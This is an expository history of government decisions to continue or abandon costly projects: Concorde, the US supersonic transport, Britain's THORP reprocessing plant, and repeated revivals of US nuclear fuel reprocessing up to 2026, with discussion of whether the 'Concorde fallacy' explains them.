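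| Leave in mid-1969 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

If France was certain to win the full £200 million, leaving at once was the worst choice. If the court would award either everything or nothing, leaving at once was cheaper than finishing as long as the chance of a full award was below three in four, and cheaper than waiting as long as it was below one in two. The decision therefore depended heavily on the legal advice, and the Attorney General was confident that Britain had no grounds to leave.

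The Cabinet chose to wait, which looked cheapest because the Attorney General thought Britain could leave without paying damages if the aircraft had proved commercially hopeless by 1969. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, was to seek French agreement to conditions for continuing, such as a minimum number of firm orders. Some ministers doubted the plan because they thought the estimate of spending until 1969 was too low, and that supporters would always argue that more time and money could solve the remaining problems.

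The first prototype flew in March 1969. Two weeks later the Attorney General advised the government on its chances of cancelling, and FlightGlobal's *RETROSPECTIVE* describes the flight as an influential consideration. A successful flight made it harder to argue that the technical problems were insoluble, so the £100 million spent while the government waited had helped to weaken its legal case for leaving.

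### What the Cabinet did not hear in 1970

In the summer of 1970 a new Conservative government had another chance to cancel Concorde. Officials at the Ministry of Technology told their minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that it was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save around £150 million. They warned that continuing beyond the 1971 test flights at twice the speed of sound would commit the government for good. Foreign Office officials thought that abandoning the project would do little harm to Britain's negotiations to join the European Economic Community. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the state airlines, urged their minister to argue for cancellation.

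The Cabinet heard little of this. According to Kelsey, Rippon told his colleagues that it was too early to judge and that Britain needed French goodwill. The Board of Trade's minister avoided saying whether the project should continue. Edward Heath, the prime minister, complained that nobody had considered the aircraft industry as a whole. Officials thought the BAC 3-11, a conventional airliner, would do more for the industry, but later that year Heath's Cabinet refused to support it, partly because the government could not afford both aircraft.

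In 1971 Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised the whole Cabinet. That November its head, Lord Rothschild, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that Britain should never have started. He still advised continuing, for political reasons. Heath had just rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, and cancelling would have cast doubt on that rescue. Negotiations with the European Community had also reopened.

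### The 1974 decision and after

The market collapsed in January 1973, when Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy. Airlines had taken options on 74 aircraft, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue. By the end of the year even the manufacturers expected to sell only about forty of the existing design. They asked for another £150 million to develop a better version, but officials from across the government rejected the idea and recommended spending only what was needed to bring the aircraft into service.

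By early 1974 British and French officials had agreed that the market for Concorde had disappeared and that this was a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground for leaving the treaty that British lawyers had sought since the 1960s. Heath's ministers concluded that they should cancel if France agreed, but then lost an election. Benn returned as Secretary of State for Industry, with a political interest in the Bristol factories where the British work was concentrated. He published the officials' costings of five options, which ranged from immediate cancellation to the manufacturers' plan, and fought in Cabinet to keep the project alive.

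In July Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to complete 16 aircraft and no more. Ken Binning, who directed the project for the British government, said they had settled it in 15 minutes, on grounds of honour. The treaty explains this decision less well than the one in 1965, because officials in both countries now accepted that there was a ground for leaving. But British officials still thought France might well sue if Britain withdrew on its own, and the French public strongly favoured the aircraft.

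Scheduled flights began in January 1976. Owen put the cost to British taxpayers at about £880 million, although inflation and devaluation account for some of the increase. British Airways later wrote off what it had paid for its aircraft and flew them at an operating profit, charging very high fares.

### Weighing the explanations

Relations with France mattered throughout, but Britain gained less from protecting them than ministers hoped. *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of Britain's withdrawal from the Airbus project, recounts that de Gaulle vetoed Britain's first application to join the European Community in 1963, soon after the treaty. In 1967, when Britain was still struggling to get in, Trend observed that staying in Concorde had not reduced French opposition. By 1970 the Foreign Office had largely dropped the argument about French relations, but ministers who wanted the aircraft continued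 to use it.

Jobs probably mattered more in 1974 than in the 1960s. More than 24,000 people in Britain worked on Concorde in the early 1970s. At a mass meeting in Bristol, someone passed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on the workers. But Michell did not remember employment ever mattering as much as European policy and technological leadership.

The timing of elections also helped the project. Barbara Castle, a Labour minister, wrote in her diary before the 1970 election that most of her colleagues thought it politically impossible to cancel Concorde before the vote and wanted to do so immediately afterwards, but Labour lost. *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007) gives a more general reason for persistence, which is that taxpayers, not investors, bear the losses. That explains why governments can afford to continue, but not why the Labour government cancelled the TSR-2 and kept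 Concorde.

### The American supersonic airliner

The United States was developing its own supersonic airliner, designed by Boeing. The federal government had spent roughly $1 billion on it by March 1971, when Congress refused to provide more money. No prototype had flown. President Nixon wanted to continue, but he could not without Congress.

Heavy past spending does not always trap a government, since the United States had also spent heavily on its project and still cancelled it. The most obvious difference is that the United States had no foreign partner to compensate. Congress could also end the project by refusing the next year's funding, whereas British ministers had promised France that they would finish the aircraft. Kelsey suggests that the United States could give up a prestigious project more easily because it had just landed people on the Moon, while many in Britain saw Concorde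 as one of their few leads over the Americans. This is plausible but hard to test, though Benn did tell the Cabinet in 1974 that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world".

### Henderson's two errors

In a 1977 article, *Two British Errors*, the economist David Henderson estimated that Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations, had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, more than 12 times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year. Henderson, who had worked on aviation policy in the 1960s, blamed the losses on the way the British government took advice. He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares everything a programme consumes with everything it yields, and stated the result in one year's prices so that early and late spending could be added together.

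He had first presented his estimates in a 1976 lecture, and later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that they were "arguably not far off the mark". They measure what the country lost by undertaking the two programmes, not how much it would have saved by stopping in 1965 or 1974.

The reactor programme had no treaty, which makes it a useful comparison. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the reactor, helped to compare it with American rivals and found it the cheapest. Sir Alec Cairncross, the government's chief economist, suspected bias. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not check the claim because the state electricity company refused to give them the figures. Other officials at the ministry feared that the design of the reactor's pressure vessel was unfinished, but the Treasury never learned of this. The Chancellor, James Callaghan, overruled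 his own doubtful officials because he did not want to damage exports, but there were none. The first station, Dungeness B, was due in 1970 and opened in 1983, at more than double its expected cost after adjusting for inflation.

*Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (Kay, 2002) compares the reactor programme to a gambler who keeps betting to recover his losses. The records of the 1965 decision suggest a different explanation, because ministers were choosing a new design on the advice of its creators.

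Henderson thought that government engineers had too much control over advice on both programmes, and that departments kept their doubts to themselves. Kelsey agrees that this was a problem in the 1950s and 1960s. The engineers who ran the Concorde division, for example, went on supporting the aircraft after other senior officials in their ministry wanted to cancel it. But the Treasury had opposed Concorde from the start, and by 1970 the advice reaching ministers was plainly hostile, and ministers themselves kept it from the Cabinet.

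Kelsey also rejects Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing. In the mid-1960s planners expected to build 150 Concordes, and the factories were equipped to produce three a month. Kelsey considers the decision to stop at 16 a disguised cancellation. In 1977 the Central Policy Review Staff advised that any long-term nuclear programme should use American-designed reactors, which it thought would save £15 billion to £20 billion over twenty years.

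This is good evidence that officials had changed their minds, but weaker evidence that the government had learned to stop failing projects. Concorde had almost no buyers by 1974, so cutting production required little foresight. Labour ministers also refused to commit to the American reactor and ordered two more of the British design. Even the advisers who favoured switching to the American reactor thought the nuclear construction industry needed those two orders to survive.

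### The "Concorde fallacy"

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1976 Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle criticised the idea that past investment should make a parent animal less willing to desert its young. They argued that natural selection should favour parents that respond to future prospects. Dawkins used Concorde as a human example of the mistake, and in 1980 he and Jane Brockmann published a paper asking whether digger wasps commit the "Concorde fallacy". When two wasps fought over the same burrow, the time each spent fighting roughly matched the amount of food it had stored there itself, regardless of how much the burrow contained in total.

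The decisions of 1965 and 1968 are poor examples of the sunk cost fallacy, because ministers had been told that leaving would cost about as much as finishing, or more. The decisions of 1970 and 1974 fit better, since officials had by then concluded that stopping was the better course. But we lack evidence that ministers continued because of past spending. The arguments in the Cabinet papers of 1966 to 1968 that Owen reproduced concern damages, diplomacy and the future of the industry, and none of the papers recommends finishing the aircraft because of the money already spent.

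The nearest thing to a sunk-cost argument is a 1964 remark by Sir Richard Way, the top official at the Ministry of Aviation. He told the Treasury that Concorde should have been stopped before the government had committed so much money and industrial effort. He may only have meant that the project had become hard to leave. Michell remembered a persistent feeling that all would be well if the project could only get over the next hump. That feeling came from misjudging how much work remained rather than from attachment to past spending.

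## THORP, a British nuclear plant opened after its purpose had faded

THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, was a factory for treating used nuclear fuel at Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England. Britain planned it in the 1970s, finished building it in about 1992 and ran it from 1994 to 2018. When the House of Commons voted on the plant in May 1978, the Liberal leader, David Steel, warned MPs that it might be as hard to withdraw from as Concorde. A treaty with France had made Concorde hard to cancel, while the obstacle for THORP was contracts between British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran Sellafield, and foreign electricity companies.

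### What reprocessing does

Used fuel from most modern reactors is still about 96 per cent uranium. Another 1 per cent is plutonium, which forms inside the reactor, and the remaining 3 per cent is waste. Reprocessing separates the three. Briggs (2007), in *British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd v Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Grohnde GmbH & Anor*, a High Court judgment on a dispute over THORP's contracts, describes the main steps:

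1. Operators keep the fuel under water, normally for five years, while some of its radioactivity dies away.
2. A machine like a large guillotine chops the fuel into short pieces behind thick concrete.
3. Hot nitric acid dissolves the uranium, plutonium and waste, leaving the metal casing behind.
4. Solvents draw the uranium and plutonium out of the liquid.
5. An evaporator concentrates the liquid waste, and another plant mixes it with molten glass, which sets in steel drums.

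Britain already reprocessed fuel from its oldest power stations, the Magnox reactors, and had a safety reason to do so because the fuel's casing corrodes in water. THORP was built for newer reactors' oxide fuel, which can stay under water for many years. The case for reprocessing oxide fuel therefore depended mainly on the value of the recovered plutonium and of the reprocessing service.

Forwood, MacKerron and Walker (2019), in *Endless Trouble*, a history of the plant, explain why both looked valuable in the 1970s. Planners expected fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and use uranium far more efficiently, to replace ordinary reactors towards the end of the century. Each breeder would need a large stock of plutonium to start. Japan and Germany also wanted breeders but had too little reprocessing capacity, and the United States was abandoning the business for fear of spreading nuclear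 weapons. BNFL saw a chance to sell them the service. (Forwood had campaigned against the plant for years, and Walker developed his idea of entrapment by studying it.)

### Promises and contracts

In 1977 a judge, Roger Parker, examined the plan in a 100-day public inquiry, known as the Windscale Inquiry after the site's old name. The campaign group Friends of the Earth argued that Britain could store its oxide fuel instead of reprocessing it. BNFL replied that proving dry storage would take too long and leave the breeders short of plutonium. Parker gave credence to a forecast of eight breeders by 2001 and two more a year after that, although Britain had built only a prototype. He concluded that the country would eventually need reprocessing and should therefore build the plant without delay.

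A need at an uncertain date is also a reason to wait, so that conclusion does not follow. Foreign customers who were ready to sign gave BNFL a better argument for speed, but Parker's report barely examined the foreign business. It also contained no cost projections, as a minister acknowledged in Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

MPs approved the plant by 224 votes to 80. Michael Heseltine, for the Conservatives, told them that the irreversible decision would come when building began, in four or five years. Tony Benn, then energy secretary, promised that Parliament could review progress at many stages. Parliament did not debate the plant's future again until 1993.

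The decision became hard to reverse before building began. By 1983 BNFL had signed contracts to reprocess 6,000 tonnes of fuel, and it later added another 1,000. Customers would pay their share of the cost of designing, building and running the plant, plus a 20 per cent fee. About two-thirds of the fuel for the first ten years was to come from abroad, and Japan would send the most. Governments backed the contracts with their own confidential agreements. Construction started in 1984 and cost about £2.8 billion in 1989 prices. Overseas customers paid most of it.

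Governments cut back their breeder programmes as energy became plentiful and accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 damaged confidence in nuclear power. Britain announced the closure of its own programme in 1990, but BNFL kept building THORP.

### The decision to open

BNFL needed permission to release radioactivity before it could start THORP, and applied for it in April 1992. This gave ministers one more chance to cancel the plant. Cancelling would still have been relatively cheap, because no used fuel had yet contaminated it. BNFL later put the cost of dismantling the plant after use at £900 million.

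Officials from several departments met at the Cabinet Office between December 1992 and July 1993. Tom Burke, an adviser to the environment secretary and a former director of Friends of the Earth, managed to present an alternative to them. Under his plan, Britain would scrap THORP and charge the plant's customers for storing their fuel. Any customer who needed plutonium could have some from Britain's large stock.

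According to Forwood and colleagues, the meeting did not take this seriously. Officials feared customers would demand their money back, and worried about Britain's reputation for keeping its contracts at a time when it was courting Japanese investment in car factories. They also thought THORP carried little financial risk, since customers would have to pay for any overrun.

The energy minister, Tim Eggar, told MPs that BNFL estimated abandoning THORP would cost the country more than £1 billion and eliminate some 3,000 jobs, even if BNFL repaid its overseas customers nothing (Hansard, 1992). By the following June, the figure being quoted was £5 billion. BNFL had added about £4 billion for everything those customers had invested, including transport costs and interest, according to Eggar's breakdown (Hansard, 1993). He said that without an agreement, the courts would have to decide whether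 BNFL owed them any of it.

The accountants Touche Ross had helped BNFL with the £1 billion estimate, but the government would not publish their report. Eggar considered the method sound but could not verify every figure. Michael Portillo, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that his department had not seen or requested the report because the Department of Trade and Industry had supplied all the information it needed (Hansard, 1994).

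On 15 December 1993 the environment secretary, John Gummer, announced that THORP could open. Of the 42,500 responses to a public consultation, 63 per cent had opposed the plant. Hansard (1993) records Labour's Chris Smith asking how the government could claim that even doubling the £900 million clean-up estimate would barely affect the case for opening, when BNFL expected a profit of only £500 million.

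Discounting may explain part of this. BNFL's £1 billion estimate used a discount rate of 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a £1 billion bill due in 40 years counts as £97 million today. BNFL could also pass some of the clean-up cost to its customers. But without the Touche Ross report, MPs could not tell whether either point answered Smith's question.

Michael Clark, a Conservative MP, asked Gummer to agree that his decision would protect jobs, fulfil export orders and "justify the expenditure put into THORP". Gummer said Clark was right, but that he would have refused permission if the science had pointed the other way. Clark's phrase is a plain appeal to sunk cost, but he used it after Gummer had made his decision, and alongside two reasons unrelated to past spending.

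### Was opening the cheaper course?

Foreign customers had paid for most of the plant. That money was a sunk cost for a Japanese utility, but a court might order BNFL to pay it back if Britain abandoned the plant. Ministers who took this possible exit cost into account were therefore not necessarily committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

On BNFL's figures, stopping would cost £1 billion plus whatever share of the £4 billion it had to repay. If a court ordered it to repay a quarter, stopping would cost £2 billion, and opening would be the better choice unless BNFL's forecast for the working plant was more than £2 billion too optimistic. If BNFL had to repay nothing, stopping would be the better choice if the forecast was more than £1 billion too optimistic.

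It was unclear how much BNFL would have to repay. Its lawyers called the contracts very robust. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, argued in Hansard's *Thermal oxide reprocessing plant* that storing the fuel might satisfy the contracts without any compensation, but he could not check because BNFL kept them secret. Walker believes that the Japanese and German utilities were eager to get out of their contracts. They had reasons not to admit it, since German law still required reprocessing and the Japanese companies needed somewhere to send their used fuel.

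Germany changed its law in May 1994, two months after THORP cut up its first fuel. German utilities soon cancelled two contracts for the plant's second decade, but BNFL gave an assurance that its business for the first ten years was unaffected (Hansard, 1995). This suggests that customers would cancel if they could, and that the main contracts were as strong as BNFL claimed.

The forecast for the working plant was the weaker part of the case. It depended on BNFL running an unfamiliar process at full scale, when its earlier attempt to reprocess oxide fuel had ended with an accident in 1973 after at most 90 tonnes. Ministers also compared opening the plant only with abandoning it, although Burke had proposed using it for storage, which would have brought in fees and left the plant uncontaminated. The contracts may well have made opening cheaper than abandonment, but the government never established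 that it was cheaper than storage.

### Whose costs counted

Walker argues in *Entrapment in large technology systems* that the commitments needed to start a large project later hold its sponsors to it. THORP fits this argument well. BNFL could not build the plant without customers, so it signed contracts, which ministers supported publicly and in agreements with other governments. By the time the breeders had gone, abandoning THORP meant breaking all of these promises at once. Walker adds that powerful organisations often create such commitments deliberately, and that nobody in 1978 or 1993 faced the question of what would happen if the plutonium had no use. Gummer did expect customers to put it into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for ordinary reactors, but he had no plan for what to do if they could not.

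Walker blames the decision to continue with THORP on an alliance between BNFL and parts of the civil service, notably the Department of Trade and Industry. In his view, Parliament and the higher levels of government deferred to this alliance. In 1992, for example, Scottish Nuclear, which ran power stations in Scotland, applied to build a dry store for its used fuel, which it expected to save £45 million a year compared with reprocessing. BNFL and the government together pressed the company to drop the plan, and it did so after BNFL offered new terms that neither company disclosed. A payment from Scottish Nuclear was income for THORP, but for Britain as a whole it was only a transfer from electricity customers to a state company. BNFL's accounts alone would show that income but not the expected savings lost by giving up the dry store.

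Gummer said his legal duty covered only health and the environment. He also considered the economics, "as if they were legally relevant", but his decision document dealt with them in three short pages. A senior official later told Walker that making the decision safe from legal challenge had submerged any debate about THORP's merits. In March 1994 a judge rejected a challenge by Greenpeace and Lancashire County Council, ruling only on whether ministers had reached their decision lawfully.

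The word "entrapment" may make ministers sound more helpless than they were. A government could abandon such a project, as Germany had done with its own reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in 1989. In 1993 a British official told Walker that "it's sometimes right to do the wrong thing", which sounds like someone defending a choice. Ministers valued jobs in a poor region, and Walker accepts that THORP provided them. Britain also tried to keep its customers from leaving: when the German government decided in 1999 to stop sending fuel abroad for reprocessing, Tony Blair joined the French prime minister in pressing it to reverse the decision.

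### How the plant performed

THORP spilled nitric acid within a week of opening and closed for almost three weeks. Leaks, blockages and corrosion slowed it for years. It also shared equipment for treating liquid waste with the older Magnox plant, whose fuel had to be reprocessed promptly. From 2002 BNFL ran THORP more slowly than it could have, to stay within the safety regulator's limits on stored liquid waste.

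Figures from Forwood and colleagues show how far the results fell short:

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel reprocessed in the first ten years | 7,000 tonnes | 5,045 tonnes |
| First 7,000 tonnes complete | 2004 | 2012–13 |
| New evaporator for liquid waste | £90 million, by about 2011 | £750 million, installed in 2017 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | 120 tonnes a year | 13.8 tonnes in nine years |

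BNFL built the mixed-oxide plant because moving pure plutonium to Japan had become politically impossible. It began without any orders for the fuel. A government review later put the plant's lifetime loss at about £2.2 billion. Much of that money was spent after 2000, so it would have counted for less in a calculation made in 1993, but the loss shows how large a cost could follow from producing plutonium that was hard to return to customers.

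The contracts protected BNFL from some of the consequences, because delays raised the price customers paid per tonne. The customers hired accountants to look for errors in the bills, telling them, "you provide the bullets so we can shoot". Some German companies withheld payment, and BNFL took them to court. No overseas customer placed a new order after the plant opened.

### The leak

On 20 April 2005 staff sent a camera into a sealed concrete cell at THORP and found 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel on the floor. The liquid had stayed inside the cell. It contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*.

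The leak came from a pipe connected to a suspended tank, which swayed when staff stirred its contents. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that inspectors thought this movement had probably cracked the pipe through metal fatigue. Design inconsistencies had allowed the tank to move, and in about 1997 BNFL had changed how it operated the tank without properly considering the effect on the pipes. The leak probably began in July 2004, and the pipe broke completely the following January. Staff discovered the leak only after noticing that the amounts of material entering and leaving the plant did not match.

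THORP's safety case, the document that sets out why a plant is safe to run, assumed that staff would detect such a leak within days, but this one lasted at least eight months. BNFL's internal inquiry found that workers had ignored instrument warnings because they believed that a new plant could not leak, although THORP was by then 11 years old. According to Modern Power Systems, the inquiry also found failings in areas including training, supervision, maintenance and hazard reporting. A court fined the operator £500,000.

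The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body set up to clean up old nuclear sites, had taken over Sellafield less than three weeks before the discovery and now had the chance to close THORP. The acid had ruined one of two essential tanks, roughly halving the rate at which the plant could work. But the authority needed income and decided to hold customers to their contracts, and regulators approved a restart in 2007. In 2011 the authority chose to finish the existing contracts rather than close early or continue beyond them. Running past 2018 would have required billions of pounds of new equipment for a service that had attracted no new foreign customers.

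### What remains

THORP cut up its last fuel on 9 November 2018. It had reprocessed 9,331 tonnes, an average of less than 400 tonnes a year, though it was designed for 1,200. The official announcement, *New era at Sellafield as Thorp reprocessing ends*, estimated its revenue at £9 billion, but by the end of 2019 nobody had published a full account of what the plant had cost and earned. The site's owners expect to use THORP's ponds until the 2070s to store used fuel, including about 5,400 tonnes from British reactors that they once planned to reprocess.

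Cleaning up and dismantling THORP will take decades. An early estimate of the cost was about £2 billion in 2019 prices, but by 2018 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority expected to spend £3.7 billion. It also attributed to THORP roughly 56 tonnes of Britain's expected 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. Some of that belonged to overseas customers. Britain took over several European customers' shares, but in 2019 Japan still had about 21 tonnes at Sellafield and had not decided what to do with it.

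For years the government hoped to turn Britain's plutonium stockpile into reactor fuel, but the companies planning new reactors did not want it. In January 2025 ministers decided instead to immobilise the plutonium, locking it into a stable solid for eventual burial.

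## Nuclear fuel reprocessing in the United States, cancelled and repeatedly revived

In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies tried and failed to build a commercial industry around reprocessing, which recovers uranium and plutonium from used nuclear fuel. THORP later did this in Britain. Only one of the American plants ever ran, and it closed in 1972. Three presidents have revived the policy since then, but no commercial plant has opened.

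In the industry's early years, American planners expected up to 1,000 power reactors by the end of the twentieth century and feared that uranium would run short. They were so sure used fuel would be reprocessed that early power stations had only small pools to hold it until it was sent away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The country now stores about 90,000 tonnes of used fuel, mostly at the power stations.

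### West Valley and Barnwell

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, said it would encourage private companies to take up reprocessing. Nuclear Fuel Services opened a plant at West Valley, near Buffalo, New York, in 1966. The government's weapons programme supplied much of the fuel, so the plant was a poor test of whether power companies would pay enough to support a private business.

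The company shut the plant in 1972 to make changes that stricter regulations required. The plant closed for good in 1976, when it became clear that it could not meet the new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). Six years of operation had left 2,500 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid. A 1980 law made the site a federal clean-up project, which later turned the liquid into glass.

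General Electric abandoned a second plant, at Morris in Illinois, in 1972. It obtained a licence to store used fuel there instead, which gave the site some salvage value. THORP's ponds are now also used to store used fuel.

The third plant was much larger. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1970. In 1974, during construction, the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could not allow large-scale reprocessing without a full environmental study. Regulators also wanted plants to solidify their liquid waste, which required more building work. That year India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from its civil programme, and opposition to commercial reprocessing grew around the world.

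### Two presidents stop it and a third relents

In the summer of 1976 President Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy. The resulting White House memo, *Nuclear policy Review* (1976), treated nuclear exports, reprocessing and waste storage as connected questions. That October Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could control the risk of plutonium reaching new weapons programmes. President Carter went further in April 1977, deferring commercial reprocessing "indefinitely" and saying that the Barnwell plant would receive "neither federal encouragement nor funding". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ended most of its proceedings on recycled plutonium.

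Carter could stop Barnwell much more easily than British ministers could have stopped Concorde, because private companies owned the plant and no treaty obliged the United States to finish it. He also hoped to discourage reprocessing abroad. A critical history published by PBS accepts that American pressure affected some decisions by other governments, but Britain went ahead with THORP and found foreign customers for it.

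On 8 October 1981 President Reagan lifted what he called the "indefinite ban". One week later Allied, one of the companies behind Barnwell, wrote to the energy secretary that reprocessing was commercially impracticable and that the project could not continue with private money alone. The government ended its funding for the plant at about the same time, and the owners abandoned it.

The timing suggests that Carter's policy was only one of the things holding Barnwell back, though it doesn't show that the plant would have failed without that policy. Even after Reagan lifted the ban, investors had good reason to expect another reversal during the decades a plant would need to pay for itself. They had just watched two presidents stop the industry and a third allow it again within five years.

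Congress then weakened the power companies' interest in reprocessing. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy* describes how the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 moved responsibility for used fuel from the industry to the federal government. The amended law allows only one site for a permanent underground store, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and opponents have blocked it for decades. Reprocessing would not avoid this problem, because current law would require its waste to go to Yucca Mountain too.

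Neither of the next two presidents supported reprocessing. In 1992 George H. W. Bush refused to let the Long Island Power Authority send the barely used fuel from the Shoreham plant to a French company for reprocessing. President Clinton announced in 1993 that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium.

### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. Carter had opposed reprocessing because it could spread nuclear weapons, but Bush presented it as a way to prevent their spread. Countries with a nuclear fuel industry would supply fuel to countries without one, then take it back after use and reprocess it, so the customers would never need plants that could also make material for bombs. The Department of Energy planned to use a new chemical process, UREX+, that would not fully separate the plutonium.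 Supporters also hoped to reduce the amount of waste that needed burying.

The partnership grew from five countries to twenty by the end of 2007, but the administration gave up the condition that made it useful against the spread of weapons by letting partners that wanted to be suppliers go on separating plutonium. The House committee that oversees federal spending complained that the administration had "abandoned any pretext" of limiting that spread.

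The programme never reached construction. In 2007 the Department of Energy offered up to $16 million to four groups of companies for technical studies and another $20 million to organisations that wanted to study possible sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Nuclear Power and Fuel Cycle Technologies* (2008) reports that the companies concluded from their studies that the technology would need decades of government support. The House committee recommended giving the programme no more money. In 2009 the Obama administration stopped work on the environmental study required before construction.

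The partnership survived as the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation, where governments still discuss fuel policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also begun work in 2007 on rules for licensing the planned plants. In 2013 its staff recommended writing the rules, but they suspended the work in 2016 and dropped it in July 2021. By then the commission thought the rules would cost $2.5 million to finish, and it expected no application for a reprocessing plant for 10 to 20 years. Seventeen months later the reactor company Oklo contacted the commission to begin preparing an application.

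### Policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14302 on 23 May 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) presents recycling and reprocessing as ways to achieve energy independence, protect national security and secure American "industrial and digital dominance". It gave the energy secretary 240 days to submit a report recommending a national policy for used fuel. The report also had to list the laws that would need to change, according to the State of Oklahoma's guide to the order, *Executive Order 14302*.

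In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make fuel, reprocess it and dispose of the waste. It received 28 applications from 26 states and picked five contenders in July. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) claims that a campus could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. On 1 December the department said it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. None was final, and Idaho was still negotiating, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

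The campuses cannot take shape until Congress approves a new place to dispose of nuclear waste, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). Local support is also uncertain. In Tennessee, commissioners in three of the five counties under consideration have voted against the campus, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026).

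The federal money announced so far is mostly for research. In November 2026 the Department of Energy chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for work on fuels containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium (World Nuclear News, *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding*, 2026). Idaho National Laboratory is receiving $7 million to study whether a type of molten salt fuel can be used repeatedly. One of its scientists told Boise State Public Radio that approving a new fuel can take up to 20 years (*These scientists are trying to reuse nuclear fuel to reduce waste*, 2026).

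The government is also negotiating with companies that might turn its surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the plutonium as a multi-billion-dollar waste liability that could become an energy asset. Britain gave up similar hopes for its plutonium in 2025.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new rules for plants that handle nuclear materials and asked for comments on how it should license reprocessing. The proposal draws on the commission's experience of licensing a plutonium fuel plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). The government abandoned that plant before it was finished.

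Private companies also have plans. Oklo is designing a recycling plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. SHINE, a fusion company, wants to open a pilot plant in the early 2030s that could handle 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year (SHINE Technologies' *SHINE Tapped for EPRI-Led Consortium Building U.S. Nuclear Fuel Recycling Capability* (2026)). American reactors add about 2,200 tonnes a year to the stockpile, so a plant that size would process less than a twentieth of each year's addition and would not reduce the existing stockpile.

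Experts disagree about whether reprocessing is worthwhile. In April 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank, argued in a report that cost, waste and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons are no longer the obstacles they were. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* notes that one of the report's three authors is designing Oklo's plant. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that the United States "for the foreseeable future" keep planning to bury its used fuel without reprocessing it.

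The three revivals had different purposes and inherited different things:

| Revival | Main justification | What it inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1981 | Support for nuclear power and private reprocessing | The Barnwell plant, which its owners abandoned within weeks |
| George W. Bush, 2006 | Limiting the spread of weapons and reducing waste | Federal research on separating fuel, but no commercial plant |
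| Trump, 2025 | Energy independence and national security | Laboratory research, surplus plutonium and regulators' experience |

The sunk-cost effect explains little here, because neither Bush nor Trump proposed to finish Barnwell or reopen West Valley, and the money spent on those plants did not make a new one cheaper.

### Was reprocessing ever closed?

Noor Maslinda Ridzuan Chun argues in *Always just over the horizon*, a 2026 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that reprocessing keeps returning because nobody ever conclusively ended it. In her account, the plants failed but the institutions and the promise survived, so a government can revive reprocessing whenever it worries about waste, scarce fuel or dependence on other countries. She compares West Valley with Barnwell and follows the changing reasons for reprocessing, from stretching uranium supplies to reducing waste,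 securing energy and, more recently, tackling climate change.

Her central claim fits the record well. Carter deferred reprocessing without outlawing it, and Good Energy Collective, a policy group, notes that no American law bans it today. A presidential statement had stopped reprocessing and another could allow it again, whereas reviving NASA's big rocket from the cancelled Constellation programme would need an act of Congress. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its new rules in 2021, it said it would still consider applications under the old ones. Even the National Academies, while advising against reprocessing for now, recommended long-term research into better methods.

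Research has also provided some continuity. In the 1960s Argonne National Laboratory ran an experimental reactor in Idaho and reprocessed its fuel by melting it. Oklo is reportedly working with Argonne on another method that avoids the usual acid process. A company starting today can draw on a laboratory that has worked on such fuel for decades, but has no commercial plant to copy.

Ridzuan Chun also makes the stronger claim that the promise of reprocessing helps the nuclear industry to keep growing, because people who believe a future plant will deal with the waste have less reason to object to new reactors. She suggests that this future stays out of reach "deliberately", which is harder to accept. If the industry relied on the promise, it had good reason to defend a set of licensing rules that would have cost only $2.5 million to finish, yet the commission dropped them partly because companies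 had shown so little interest. The industry may still benefit from the promise without deliberately keeping it alive.

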